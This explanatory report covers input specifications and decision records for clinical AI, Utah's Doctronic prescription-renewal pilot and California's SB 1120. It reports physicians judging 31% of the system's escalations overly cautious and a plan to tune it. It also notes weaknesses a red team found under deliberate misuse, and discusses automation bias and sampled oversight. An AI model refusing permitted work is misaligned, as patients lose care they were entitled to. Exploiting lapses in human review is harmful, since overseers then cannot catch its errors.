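# Permitted Inputs and Decision Records for AI Systems in Clinical Care

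## What an AI system reads and what a record of its decision holds

Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft visit notes, flag patients who may be getting worse, propose treatments and, in a Utah pilot, renew prescriptions. Each output depends on the system's inputs, which are any information it receives when it produces that output, such as a laboratory value, a note, an image, a patient's answer or a guideline. Most inputs come from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart in which a care provider keeps notes, results, diagnoses, orders and medicines. Two documents help people check whether an output was sound. An input specification lists in writing what the system may use for a stated task. A decision record is the stored account of one decision: what the system read and when, its version, what it proposed or did, and who reviewed it.

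Older decision-support software applied a rule or a statistical model to a fixed set of values and returned a warning or a score, so anyone who knew the design knew the inputs. An AI agent's inputs are harder to know from its design. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe software that breaks a goal into steps, queries the chart or a guideline, interprets the results and picks its next step, sometimes over hours or days. *Agentic AI*, a testing framework from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), excludes static predictive models and one-shot summaries from the category, and warns that nobody can write out a single correct workflow for many agents in advance. An agent may therefore read different things in two runs on similar patients, and only a record of the particular run can establish what it read.

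### Four sets of information

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium in the blood. Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so prescribers check it from time to time. Her latest result on file, from 30 days ago, is a normal 4.4 millimoles per litre. At 8:05 this morning a nurse draws a new sample. At 10:02 an AI system opens the chart, reads the 4.4 and proposes continuing the drug. At 10:12 the new result, 5.8, reaches the chart. That is high enough that a prescriber would want to repeat the test and reconsider the drug. A doctor approves the proposal at 10:40.

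The widest set of information is everything that was true about the patient, whether or not anyone had recorded it. At 10:02 her potassium was already high, although nobody had the result yet. She may also have started using a salt substitute made of potassium chloride, which was never noted in any chart.

The permitted inputs are a narrower set that the system's specification, a contract or a law allows it to use for this task. The inputs the system actually read are another set, which may include some that were not permitted. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook for academic medical centres, notes that many commercial tools ask for broad access to the chart at setup because this makes integration simpler. An agent with such access can read far more than its task requires. An access log, which lists who or what opened which record and when, will show what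 the agent opened but not what it based a decision on.

That last set, the inputs that changed the output, is usually the smallest and the hardest to identify. An agent might open two hundred results and make the same proposal even if nearly all of them were missing. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests removing results from the chart to find out which ones an agent relied on. The agent's written reasons are weaker evidence because the same system produces them.

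### What "permitted" can mean

People use "permitted" for three different things, and an input can pass on one count and fail on another.

To a lawyer, a permitted input is data that the system may lawfully access. In the United States, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital often needs a business associate agreement, a contract on how it will protect and use the data. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises in *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) that these agreements describe the permitted access and use. A patient's consent can further limit which data the system may use. CHAI (2026) recommends in its July guidance on AI agents that the scope of this consent travel with the data from one tool to the next, so that a later agent declines work the patient never agreed to.

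A developer is more likely to mean that the system's testing covered the input. Accuracy figures apply only to the inputs tested, and the test has to use them as they stood at the moment of use. Developers get this wrong. *CDSS-RM*, a reference model for decision-support software, says it is not uncommon for reported performance to be too optimistic because the model learned from variables that are not normally available at the point of decision. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the error can be. A model was trained to predict a stand-in for death, using diagnoses dated earlier than anyone could have read them, and scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It scored 0.965 when the test also included backdated diagnoses, which a system at the bedside could not have. It scored 0.642 when the test histories held only what was readable at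 the time, while a model trained on properly timed information scored 0.829.

For a clinician, a permitted input should be adequate for the task. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that an input can arrive in time and still be unsuitable because of how it was produced, for instance if a doctor ordered the test because they already suspected the disease. An input can also be too old. The month-old potassium value of 4.4 was lawful to read, and developers may well have tested the system on values just as old, but it was a poor basis for a decision that morning because the laboratory was already running a new test. Conversely, notes on addiction treatment may be exactly what a prescriber needs but off limits because the patient has not agreed to share them.

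### When it happened, when the chart had it, when the system read it

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists the times that one laboratory result can carry: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the validated final result. A reviewer of an AI decision can usually manage with three times. The event time is when something happened to the patient (the blood draw at 8:05). The entry time is when the information became readable in the chart (10:12). The read time is when the system took in the information. The 5.8 has no read time.

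Chart entries routinely lag the events they record. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a median delay of 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. *MILM* (2026) found that 24 hours into an intensive-care stay, about 2.7 laboratory values per patient (3.3%) and roughly 14% of radiology notes were still outstanding. The share is small, but the missing values cluster at the end of the period, where they tend to be most informative. Staff also often carry out a spoken order before anyone enters it in the chart, and *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* warns that software monitoring the chart may then raise a false alarm.

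Yang and colleagues turn the first two times into a rule. For a decision at time τ, an event *e* counts as a possible input only if

t_event(*e*) ≤ τ and t_available(*e*) ≤ τ.

One patient in their data had blood drawn for a thyroid test 40.1 hours after admission, and the result became readable at 48.1 hours. The rule excludes this result from a decision at 44.1 hours, but a filter on event time alone would have included it. When a source gives no entry time, their software uses the event time and flags it as a guess, so that a later user can reject it.

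The rule determines what a system could have read, but not whether the system read it, because the system may work from a copy of the chart that lags behind the original. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports an average delay of about three minutes between a clinician's entry and its use by a live model that predicts how long operations will last. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns of copies that are hours old. Only a log of the system's own reads shows when it read an entry.

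### The fields of the two documents

For each permitted input, a specification should give the source, the maximum age, the conditions on quality, and what the system does when the input is missing. Part of one for the invented system might look like this (the limits are invented too, and no guide to practice):

| Input | Source | Maximum age | Quality condition | If missing or too old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
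| Potassium | Hospital laboratory | 90 days | Final result; no damaged blood cells in the sample, which can raise the reading falsely | Escalate to the prescriber |
| Kidney function | Hospital laboratory | 90 days | Final result | Escalate to the prescriber |
| Current medicines | EHR list and pharmacy dispensing record | Same day | The two lists agree | Ask the patient, then escalate |
| Blood pressure | Clinic or home cuff | 6 months | At least two readings | Request a reading |

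Escalation means that the system hands the case to a clinician instead of acting. The last column needs the most care, because a system with no instruction for what to do when data is missing may proceed without the data.

A list of forbidden inputs is useful as well. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for checking an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. It sorts patient context into required, optional and prohibited fields for an outside evidence tool. In its example, the care setting is required, the type of insurer is optional, and the patient's name, birth date and telephone number are prohibited.

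The same framework has one of the fuller designs for a decision record. Wu and colleagues have run it on old hospital records and simulated patients, never in live care, so it shows what such a record can hold and leaves open whether anyone would use it well. Adapted to the potassium case, with a few entries added, the fields are these:

| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Case and trigger | Renewal request, 10:01 |
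| Versions | Model, instructions and input specification in force |
| Inputs read | Potassium 4.4; event, entry and read times; source |
| Inputs sought and not found | None |
| Snapshot | Copy of everything the system received at 10:02 |
| Rules applied | Potassium within 90 days: met |
| Proposal and rejected alternatives | Continue lisinopril; no alternative on file |
| Review | Doctor's name, what the screen displayed, approval at 10:40, reason |
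| Action and result | Renewal sent to the pharmacy at 10:41 |

The entry for an input's source is part of its provenance, the information on where the data came from and which people or systems produced or changed it. HL7, the standards body for health data, has a format for recording provenance. Provenance also has to cover the AI system's own additions. CHAI's guide calls for clearly marking each data point that an agent added or changed, because the next system to open the chart may otherwise treat AI-generated text as a clinician's observation.

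Wu and colleagues protect the snapshot by storing a hash with it. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it no longer matches if anyone alters that content. They acknowledge that an insider with enough privileges could still cut off or replace part of the log, so they also want codes deposited regularly with an outside party.

The prototype in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) keeps a much simpler record. It logs when the agent ran, which period of data the agent examined, how much data it had, what it decided and the reasons it gave. A reviewer can tell from this log whether the agent decided on very little data, but may not be able to reconstruct the decision.

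### Review before and after the action

In a review before the action, a person or a fixed rule checks the proposal. In a review after the action, someone examines all the decisions already carried out, a sample of them, or those behind an incident. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the action without prior review only where staff can readily reverse the action, the volume rules out individual checks, and some mechanism catches unusual cases before they do harm. It calls for explicit approval of every change to a patient's medicines.

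Approval is a weak safeguard if the approver barely reads the proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the handbook, it should grow with the machine's reliability, so a clinician who has approved 200 proposals without incident will read the next one less carefully. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The count doesn't show whether the cause was automation bias, haste or honest disagreement. A record of what the screen displayed, how long the approver had it open and what reason they gave would provide some evidence for telling these apart.

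The approver needs the record to show only the proposal, the inputs that matter with their ages, and anything the system looked for and did not find. The approver also needs to see the current chart, while a later reviewer needs a fixed snapshot. Wu and colleagues lock the check to a snapshot so that everybody judges the same facts. But an approver at 10:40 who sees only the snapshot from 10:02 will approve a renewal even when newer information in the live chart weighs against it. Wu and colleagues included out-of-date snapshots among the five kinds of fault they planted in test transactions, and their checks caught that kind in at least 99% of the simulated cases. However, they had derived the faults from their own checks, and they say that an independent set is still needed.

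The record should also include each rejection and the reason for it. When Chen and colleagues gave AI systems a correction that stated the problem and the right action, the systems repaired 73.6% of their first errors, compared with 24.8% after a bare rejection. But the systems also made new, potentially unsafe decisions after 30.2% of those corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A revised proposal therefore needs its own record and review.

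Hindsight can distort a review done after the action, because the warning signs look obvious to a reviewer who knows how the case ended. Chen and colleagues replayed patients' cases in steps and had each AI decision judged only on the evidence released by that step, with no penalty for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. For their Chinese hospital cohort, they had to reconstruct from free text the day on which each fact became knowable. Dating facts only to the day would not show whether one became knowable ten minutes before or after a decision.

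Suppose the woman with the potassium of 5.8 arrives in hospital next week with a disturbed heart rhythm, and a reviewer opens her chart. It shows a blood sample taken at 8:05, a result filed at 10:12 and a renewal signed at 10:40. These entries fit three faults, each needing a different repair. The system may have had the 5.8 and not acted on it, which is the obvious conclusion, but it may also have worked from last night's copy of the chart or never used potassium at all. If an access log shows that the system opened the chart only once, at 10:02, it could not have read the 5.8, because the result had not yet been filed. The log would still not show whether potassium played any part in the decision.

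The decision record shows that the system read a 30-day-old value, which was within its 90-day limit, so it followed its specification. The specification was at fault because it did not cover tests in progress, and the chart at 10:02 already listed a potassium sample on its way to the laboratory. The approval screen was also at fault because it showed the doctor information that was 38 minutes old, when the 5.8 result had been in the chart for 28 minutes. The reviewer would have to run the decision again to find out whether the system would have proposed anything different with the 5.8 result.

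## Pharmacy records or the full chart in Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the pilot as the first in the country with state approval for an AI system to take part in prescription renewal decisions. The system uses the patient's answers and a dispensing record, which lists the prescriptions pharmacies have filled but not the clinical reasons for them. It can renew a blood-pressure drug without opening the patient's chart, and whether the state should allow that became one of the main disputes about the pilot.

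### A renewal request, step by step

The pilot operates under a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic, and in return Doctronic must follow its own proposal. That proposal, Schedule B of the contract, is the closest thing the pilot has to an input specification.

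Suppose the woman from the invented case wants more lisinopril. The drug is among the 192 on the agreement's list, so she can ask for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. She opens an account and verifies her identity through an outside service, which also stops people from collecting extra refills under several names. Before the chatbot discusses her prescription, Doctronic must tell her that she is using generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and where she can complain.

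She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If the two don't match, it stops the renewal and gives her an email address for technical support. If they match, Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

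Most of the information comes from the conversation that follows. The chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms and recent illnesses, and whether she has completed the appropriate monitoring tests. She can truthfully answer yes to the question about tests, because she had a potassium test a month ago and a nurse drew another sample this morning. Schedule B does not require the system to obtain either result.

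The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case. Reasons to escalate include conflicting information, clinical complexity and signs of a drug complication, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. That doctor works for Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

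Rearranged as an input specification, Schedule B looks like this:

| Input | Source | Maximum age | If missing or in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Outside identity service | Not stated | Turn the patient away |
| Existing prescription | Photograph of label or bottle | Not stated | Turn the patient away |
| Latest prescription | Surescripts | Most recent available | Escalate if dose or schedule differs |
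| Reason for the drug, effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms | Patient's answers | Given at the time of the request | Escalate if answers conflict |
| Monitoring tests | Patient's answer on whether they took place | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row is the weak one because Schedule B does not define which tests are appropriate for which drug or how recent they must be, so "completed" could mean last week or two years ago.

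Doctronic promises to log "every decision point" and to keep the log available for review. The agreement doesn't list the log's fields, so it is unclear whether the log includes the Surescripts response as it arrived, the patient's exact words or the model version. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient, but Schedule A exempts Doctronic's AI system from that duty. If something went wrong, a patient might have no copy of the chatbot's questions or their own answers.

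### What a dispensing record leaves out

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) discusses the missing chart. The Office describes the Surescripts data as a fill record and the chart as a clinical narrative. Surescripts would show that a patient collects an antidepressant every month, but the chart would include another doctor's new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which bears on whether the patient should take it. The chart would also show a recent pregnancy, a run of low blood-pressure readings, or a creatinine result showing that the kidneys can no longer clear metformin, a diabetes drug. A hospital may also have stopped a medicine at discharge while the prescription stays active in the pharmacy data.

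The Office then compares Doctronic with other ways of renewing prescriptions. Emergency doctors often rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines for people whose earlier records they typically cannot get. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through refill requests with only a limited look at recent results. Utah also lets pharmacists provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. The Office concludes that a chart requirement would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing channels do not meet.

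This comparison doesn't distinguish the records a prescriber has available from those the prescriber reads. A clinician handling renewal requests can open the chart if a request looks odd, while Doctronic's system has no chart to open. It is hard to say how often clinicians do open it, and the Office concedes that national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. The pharmacist's emergency refill is an even weaker precedent because it is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days at a time and do so more than once.

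The Office raises part of this objection itself. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but a text exchange with a chatbot provides neither an examination nor a memory of the patient. The Office also accepts that missing information matters most when managing chronic disease over the long term, which is what the pilot covers.

### Why the state preferred encouragement to a requirement

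The memorandum offers three options. Under option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's chart through a health-data exchange network or the patient agreed to a free telehealth visit. After such a visit, Doctronic would keep its own chart. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend the same two steps on the patient's first or second visit to the platform. A patient who declined could still get the renewal, but Doctronic would have to record a reason, such as having no previous doctor or wanting privacy. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

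The Office recommended option B, largely because it feared that option A would exclude people from the service. It cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. That figure overstates how many people option A would exclude, because patients with no doctor and no retrievable chart could still take the free visit and would lose the service only if they refused it.

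Access matters because people who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links poor adherence to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, but that estimate covers every reason for missing doses. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of poor adherence to friction in getting a prescription. Neither figure measures how much of that friction the pilot removes. About three months into the pilot, the Office acknowledged on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

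The argument for option B depends most on the drug list. According to the Office, the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which are the ones for which a chart would matter most. The list in the agreement doesn't support this. It includes metformin, statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and the memorandum names kidney, liver and thyroid tests as useful chart information. The list also includes lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise potassium. A few pages after saying that drugs needing routine monitoring are excluded, the Office proposes conditions based on laboratory tests for four drugs still on the list.

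The Office also relies on the physician who checks every renewal in the pilot's first phase, but that check is temporary and so a poor basis for a lasting rule about inputs. Another argument for option B is that it would produce data on why patients decline to share their charts. These data would be useful in the decision record's entry for inputs sought and not found, because a later reviewer could distinguish a patient whose chart was unreachable from one who did not want it read. But after a refusal, the system would still decide on the patient's answers and the dispensing record alone.

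### Conditions for single drugs

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about particular medicines on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed the following:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythm | Remove it from the list, and on the same reasoning other drugs of its class |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against blood clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological signs, new interacting drugs and procedures before each refill, and escalate on any "yes"; first fill of 30 days; physician visit at about day 90 and review twice a year after that; current laboratory values on file |
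| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are corticosteroids | No autonomous renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 to reassess electrolytes and blood pressure |

A basic metabolic panel is a blood test that includes sodium, potassium and kidney function. Chlorthalidone can push sodium and potassium too low, so this condition adds an input that the renewal decision was missing. It is much closer to a usable specification than Schedule B's question about completed tests, because it names the test and a time limit. The time limit is ambiguous, though, and a programmer would have to choose between two readings. "Within 30 days of the first refill" could mean that the result must be less than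 30 days old when the system renews the drug, or that the patient has 30 days afterwards to get tested.

It is also unclear whose records would contain the panel. Under option B, a patient may refuse both the chart retrieval and the telehealth visit, which would leave Doctronic with no laboratory results for her. If the company enforces the chlorthalidone condition, she must supply the result another way or go without the renewal. For drugs with laboratory conditions, the Office is therefore proposing something close to the hard requirement it rejected for the pilot as a whole.

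The memorandum's new conditions also cover drugs unevenly. The conditions meant to prevent bleeding omit ticagrelor, another drug on the list that prevents clots. The memorandum requires a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for lisinopril, or for hydrochlorothiazide and furosemide, which are also diuretics that disturb electrolytes. The woman with the rising potassium could meet every new condition and still get her renewal without anyone looking at her potassium level.

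It is only partly clear how much of the package the state adopted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck that the AI office prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, lists several "pilot enhancements": better requirements on EHRs and continuity of care, a clarified process for certain drugs, third-party validation of the reported data, and the removal of one drug. That drug is probably flecainide, the only one the memorandum proposed by name for removal. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs, which is consistent with removing one from a list of 192. HealthDay (2026), however, reports that the state dropped two.

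The slides also list changes to Doctronic's terms of service to clarify liability. The Office had wanted to delete a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop Doctronic from applying its damages cap, the greater of $200 or six months' fees, to renewal decisions. On the chart, the slides do not specify whether the better requirements amount to option B or mention chlorthalidone. The Office's director must approve changes to Schedule B in writing, so the exact terms should be on paper.

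### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The Office wrote its memorandum two weeks after a public dispute with the state's medical regulators. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of doses, side effects, contraindications and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May and added that laboratory work may be overdue when a patient asks for a renewal.

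The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the state considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care". Practising medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The reply also notes that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that they should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

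The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record unanimous votes on 21 May to ratify the letter and to seek a meeting with the AI office on how to regulate such pilots. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, also said that the AI system can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave out parts of their history, intentionally or not. This concern is central to Schedule B. The Board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

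The state's reply only partly addresses the Board's letter. The Board objected to renewals without a clinical assessment, which are expected in later phases under the agreement. The state answered that a doctor was still checking every renewal. Whether this check amounts to the assessment the Board had in mind depends on what the doctor can see.

### Five months of results

Every month, Doctronic must report to the Office how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report must also include complaints, trends that the company's physicians have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without identifying details. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. None of these duties covers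 inputs, such as how often the system renewed a drug without a recent laboratory value.

About three months in, the Office had received two monthly reports. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its doctors and its system disagreed. An outside team that tried to break the system had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

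In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both give its percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| System's output | Requests | Physician's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal recommended (72%) | 720 | About 655 agreed (91%); about 65 wanted more information (9%) |
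| Escalated to a physician (28%) | 280 | About 193 agreed (69%); about 87 found it overly cautious (31%) |

Across both rows, the physician and the system agreed in about 85% of cases. Neither article gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the 91% comes from 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, but with 910 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%. The state must have the counts, since the agreement requires them every month.

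A larger problem is that, as TechTarget describes the results, the reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI system had gathered. Their agreement tests whether the system draws reasonable conclusions from its inputs, but it is a poor test of whether those inputs were sufficient, because the physicians lacked the same information the system did.

In the invented case, the woman says she feels well, has no side effects and has done her blood tests. Surescripts shows the same dose of lisinopril for two years. The system recommends renewal, and a careful physician reading that summary might well agree. That agreement would count as a success in the pilot, although a laboratory across town has a result showing that her potassium is 5.8. More reviewers would not help unless one of them could see the chart.

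A good reviewer notices when information is missing. That seems to have happened in the other 9% of recommended renewals, where the physicians asked for more information, such as laboratory results, rather than judging the renewal wrong. The disagreements in this pilot were therefore about the inputs. The share of cases with inadequate inputs could be higher than 9%, since a physician who doesn't think of a missing test won't ask for it.

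A second physician then reviewed these requests for information and considered most of them unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. That figure is less reassuring if only the disagreements went to a second physician, because the second review could then raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer procedure would have two physicians independently review the same random sample, including renewals the first physician approved. The state would also need this procedure to support the claim in its slides that physicians agree with the system as often as with each other.

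The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review, which the American College of Physicians (2026) wants finished before the system renews anything on its own. In a June letter to the Board, the College argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe for independent use, and warned of automation bias among the doctors who check it. The College wants evaluators to look for significant problems the system missed, as well as count how often the system agrees with a clinician.

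One way to do that would be to give some reviewers the full chart. If patients consent to chart retrieval, as option B encourages, an evaluator could take a random sample of their renewals and have one physician judge each case using only what the system had gathered, while another also used the chart. The difference between their judgments would measure how much worse decisions are without the chart. Patients who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the result would not apply to everyone, but it would answer the question in the memorandum better than comparisons with emergency departments.

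The escalations raise a different worry, that Doctronic could loosen the system based on the judgments of physicians who may not have seen the chart either. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that its physicians considered overly cautious. The state's data sheet, by contrast, describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the agreement rates so far will apply to an older version. TechTarget cites a related warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that vendors can make significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at first.

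### From review before the action to review after it

The plan reduces physician review in three phases. In phase one, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, which is less review than the agreement requires.

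*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no figure that the company must reach before the next phase begins. The state's reply to the Board requires only that Doctronic demonstrate "consistent safety".

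A physician who spots a problem in phase one can stop the renewal, but in phase two the patient may already have the pills, so the physician has to reach her and undo the decision. A short delay may do little harm for most drugs on the list, but even a few days could matter for a patient on lisinopril whose potassium is already high.

Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal. The agreement runs for twelve months from late October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to twelve months.

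Utah approved three more clinical pilots in October 2026, two of which involve prescriptions. The announcement also included outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). August AI's system is similar to Doctronic's. It renews non-controlled long-term medicines for stable adults, checks each request against Surescripts, and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). At first, licensed prescribers review the refills in advance, and the company needs written approval from regulators to reduce that oversight.

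Nolla Health's app goes further because it can start a treatment. It scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face from five angles, considers the score alongside the patient's answers about their health, and picks one of eight skin medicines. According to HealthDay, the first 100 patients' cases are reviewed beforehand, the next 400 are reviewed weekly afterwards, and then at least 10% are checked monthly. A physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board oversees the reviews, a concession the Board did not get in the Doctronic pilot.

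Agreement between physician and system should mean more in Nolla's case, because the photographs are the main evidence and the reviewing physician can judge the acne from them independently. But knowing the reasons not to prescribe may still depend on what the patient chose to disclose. Nolla's agreement does set a pass mark for the app to advance, which is at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that disqualify a patient or require immediate escalation.

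### What 250 clean cases can rule out

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because rare errors often fail to appear in a small sample. If the system makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 250 cases, the bound is about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate.

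| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals would therefore get through the 250 cases in phase one without an error about 78% of the time, so those cases cannot distinguish it from a system that is ten times safer. Whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the error and on how often clinicians make the same one, which nobody in Utah has measured.

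Nolla's rule on hard stops is also weaker than it sounds, because only patients with a hard stop can show whether the app misses it. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

The table's assumptions also favor the companies. It assumes that each patient has one renewal and that the cases are independent and typical of future ones. Doctronic's list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients average about 1.3 per drug, and a few common drugs will account for most requests. Finding no serious errors in statin renewals would provide very little evidence about apixaban renewals. The table also assumes that physicians recognize every serious error, but clinicians who check AI-drafted text miss some errors. If physicians catch only half of the serious errors, because they lack the chart or read the system's summary too quickly, the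 bound for 250 cases with no serious errors found rises from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Errors are more likely to go unnoticed in phase three, when physicians review only a sample of renewals. If ten of 10,000 renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a random 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of the ten, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. Over several months the samples would probably include at least one, but physicians would catch it only if they could recognize the error from the information in front of them.

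Until then, the state would depend on someone reporting harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but the woman with high potassium would go to a hospital, where the staff treating her heart rhythm might not know that a chatbot had renewed her prescription.

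## California's list of permitted inputs for coverage decisions

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lists the permitted inputs for software that health insurers use to decide whether to pay for care. The list is part of a statute, unlike Doctronic's inputs, which Utah set out in a contract with one company. According to the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" (*California SB 1120*, 2024), so an insurer cannot escape it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

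### How an insurer decides that care is necessary

Health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary care, which roughly means care that the patient's condition calls for under accepted clinical standards. Insurers check this through utilization review, which they may do before treatment (prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives.

A rehabilitation facility that wants to keep a patient longer sends the insurer a request with the diagnosis, the therapy notes and the number of days requested. The insurer compares these with its written criteria. If the request clearly meets them, staff or software can approve it; otherwise, it goes to a clinician. California gave these decisions to licensed professionals before SB 1120, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Once the insurer has the information it needs, it must answer an ordinary request within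 five business days and an urgent one within 72 hours.

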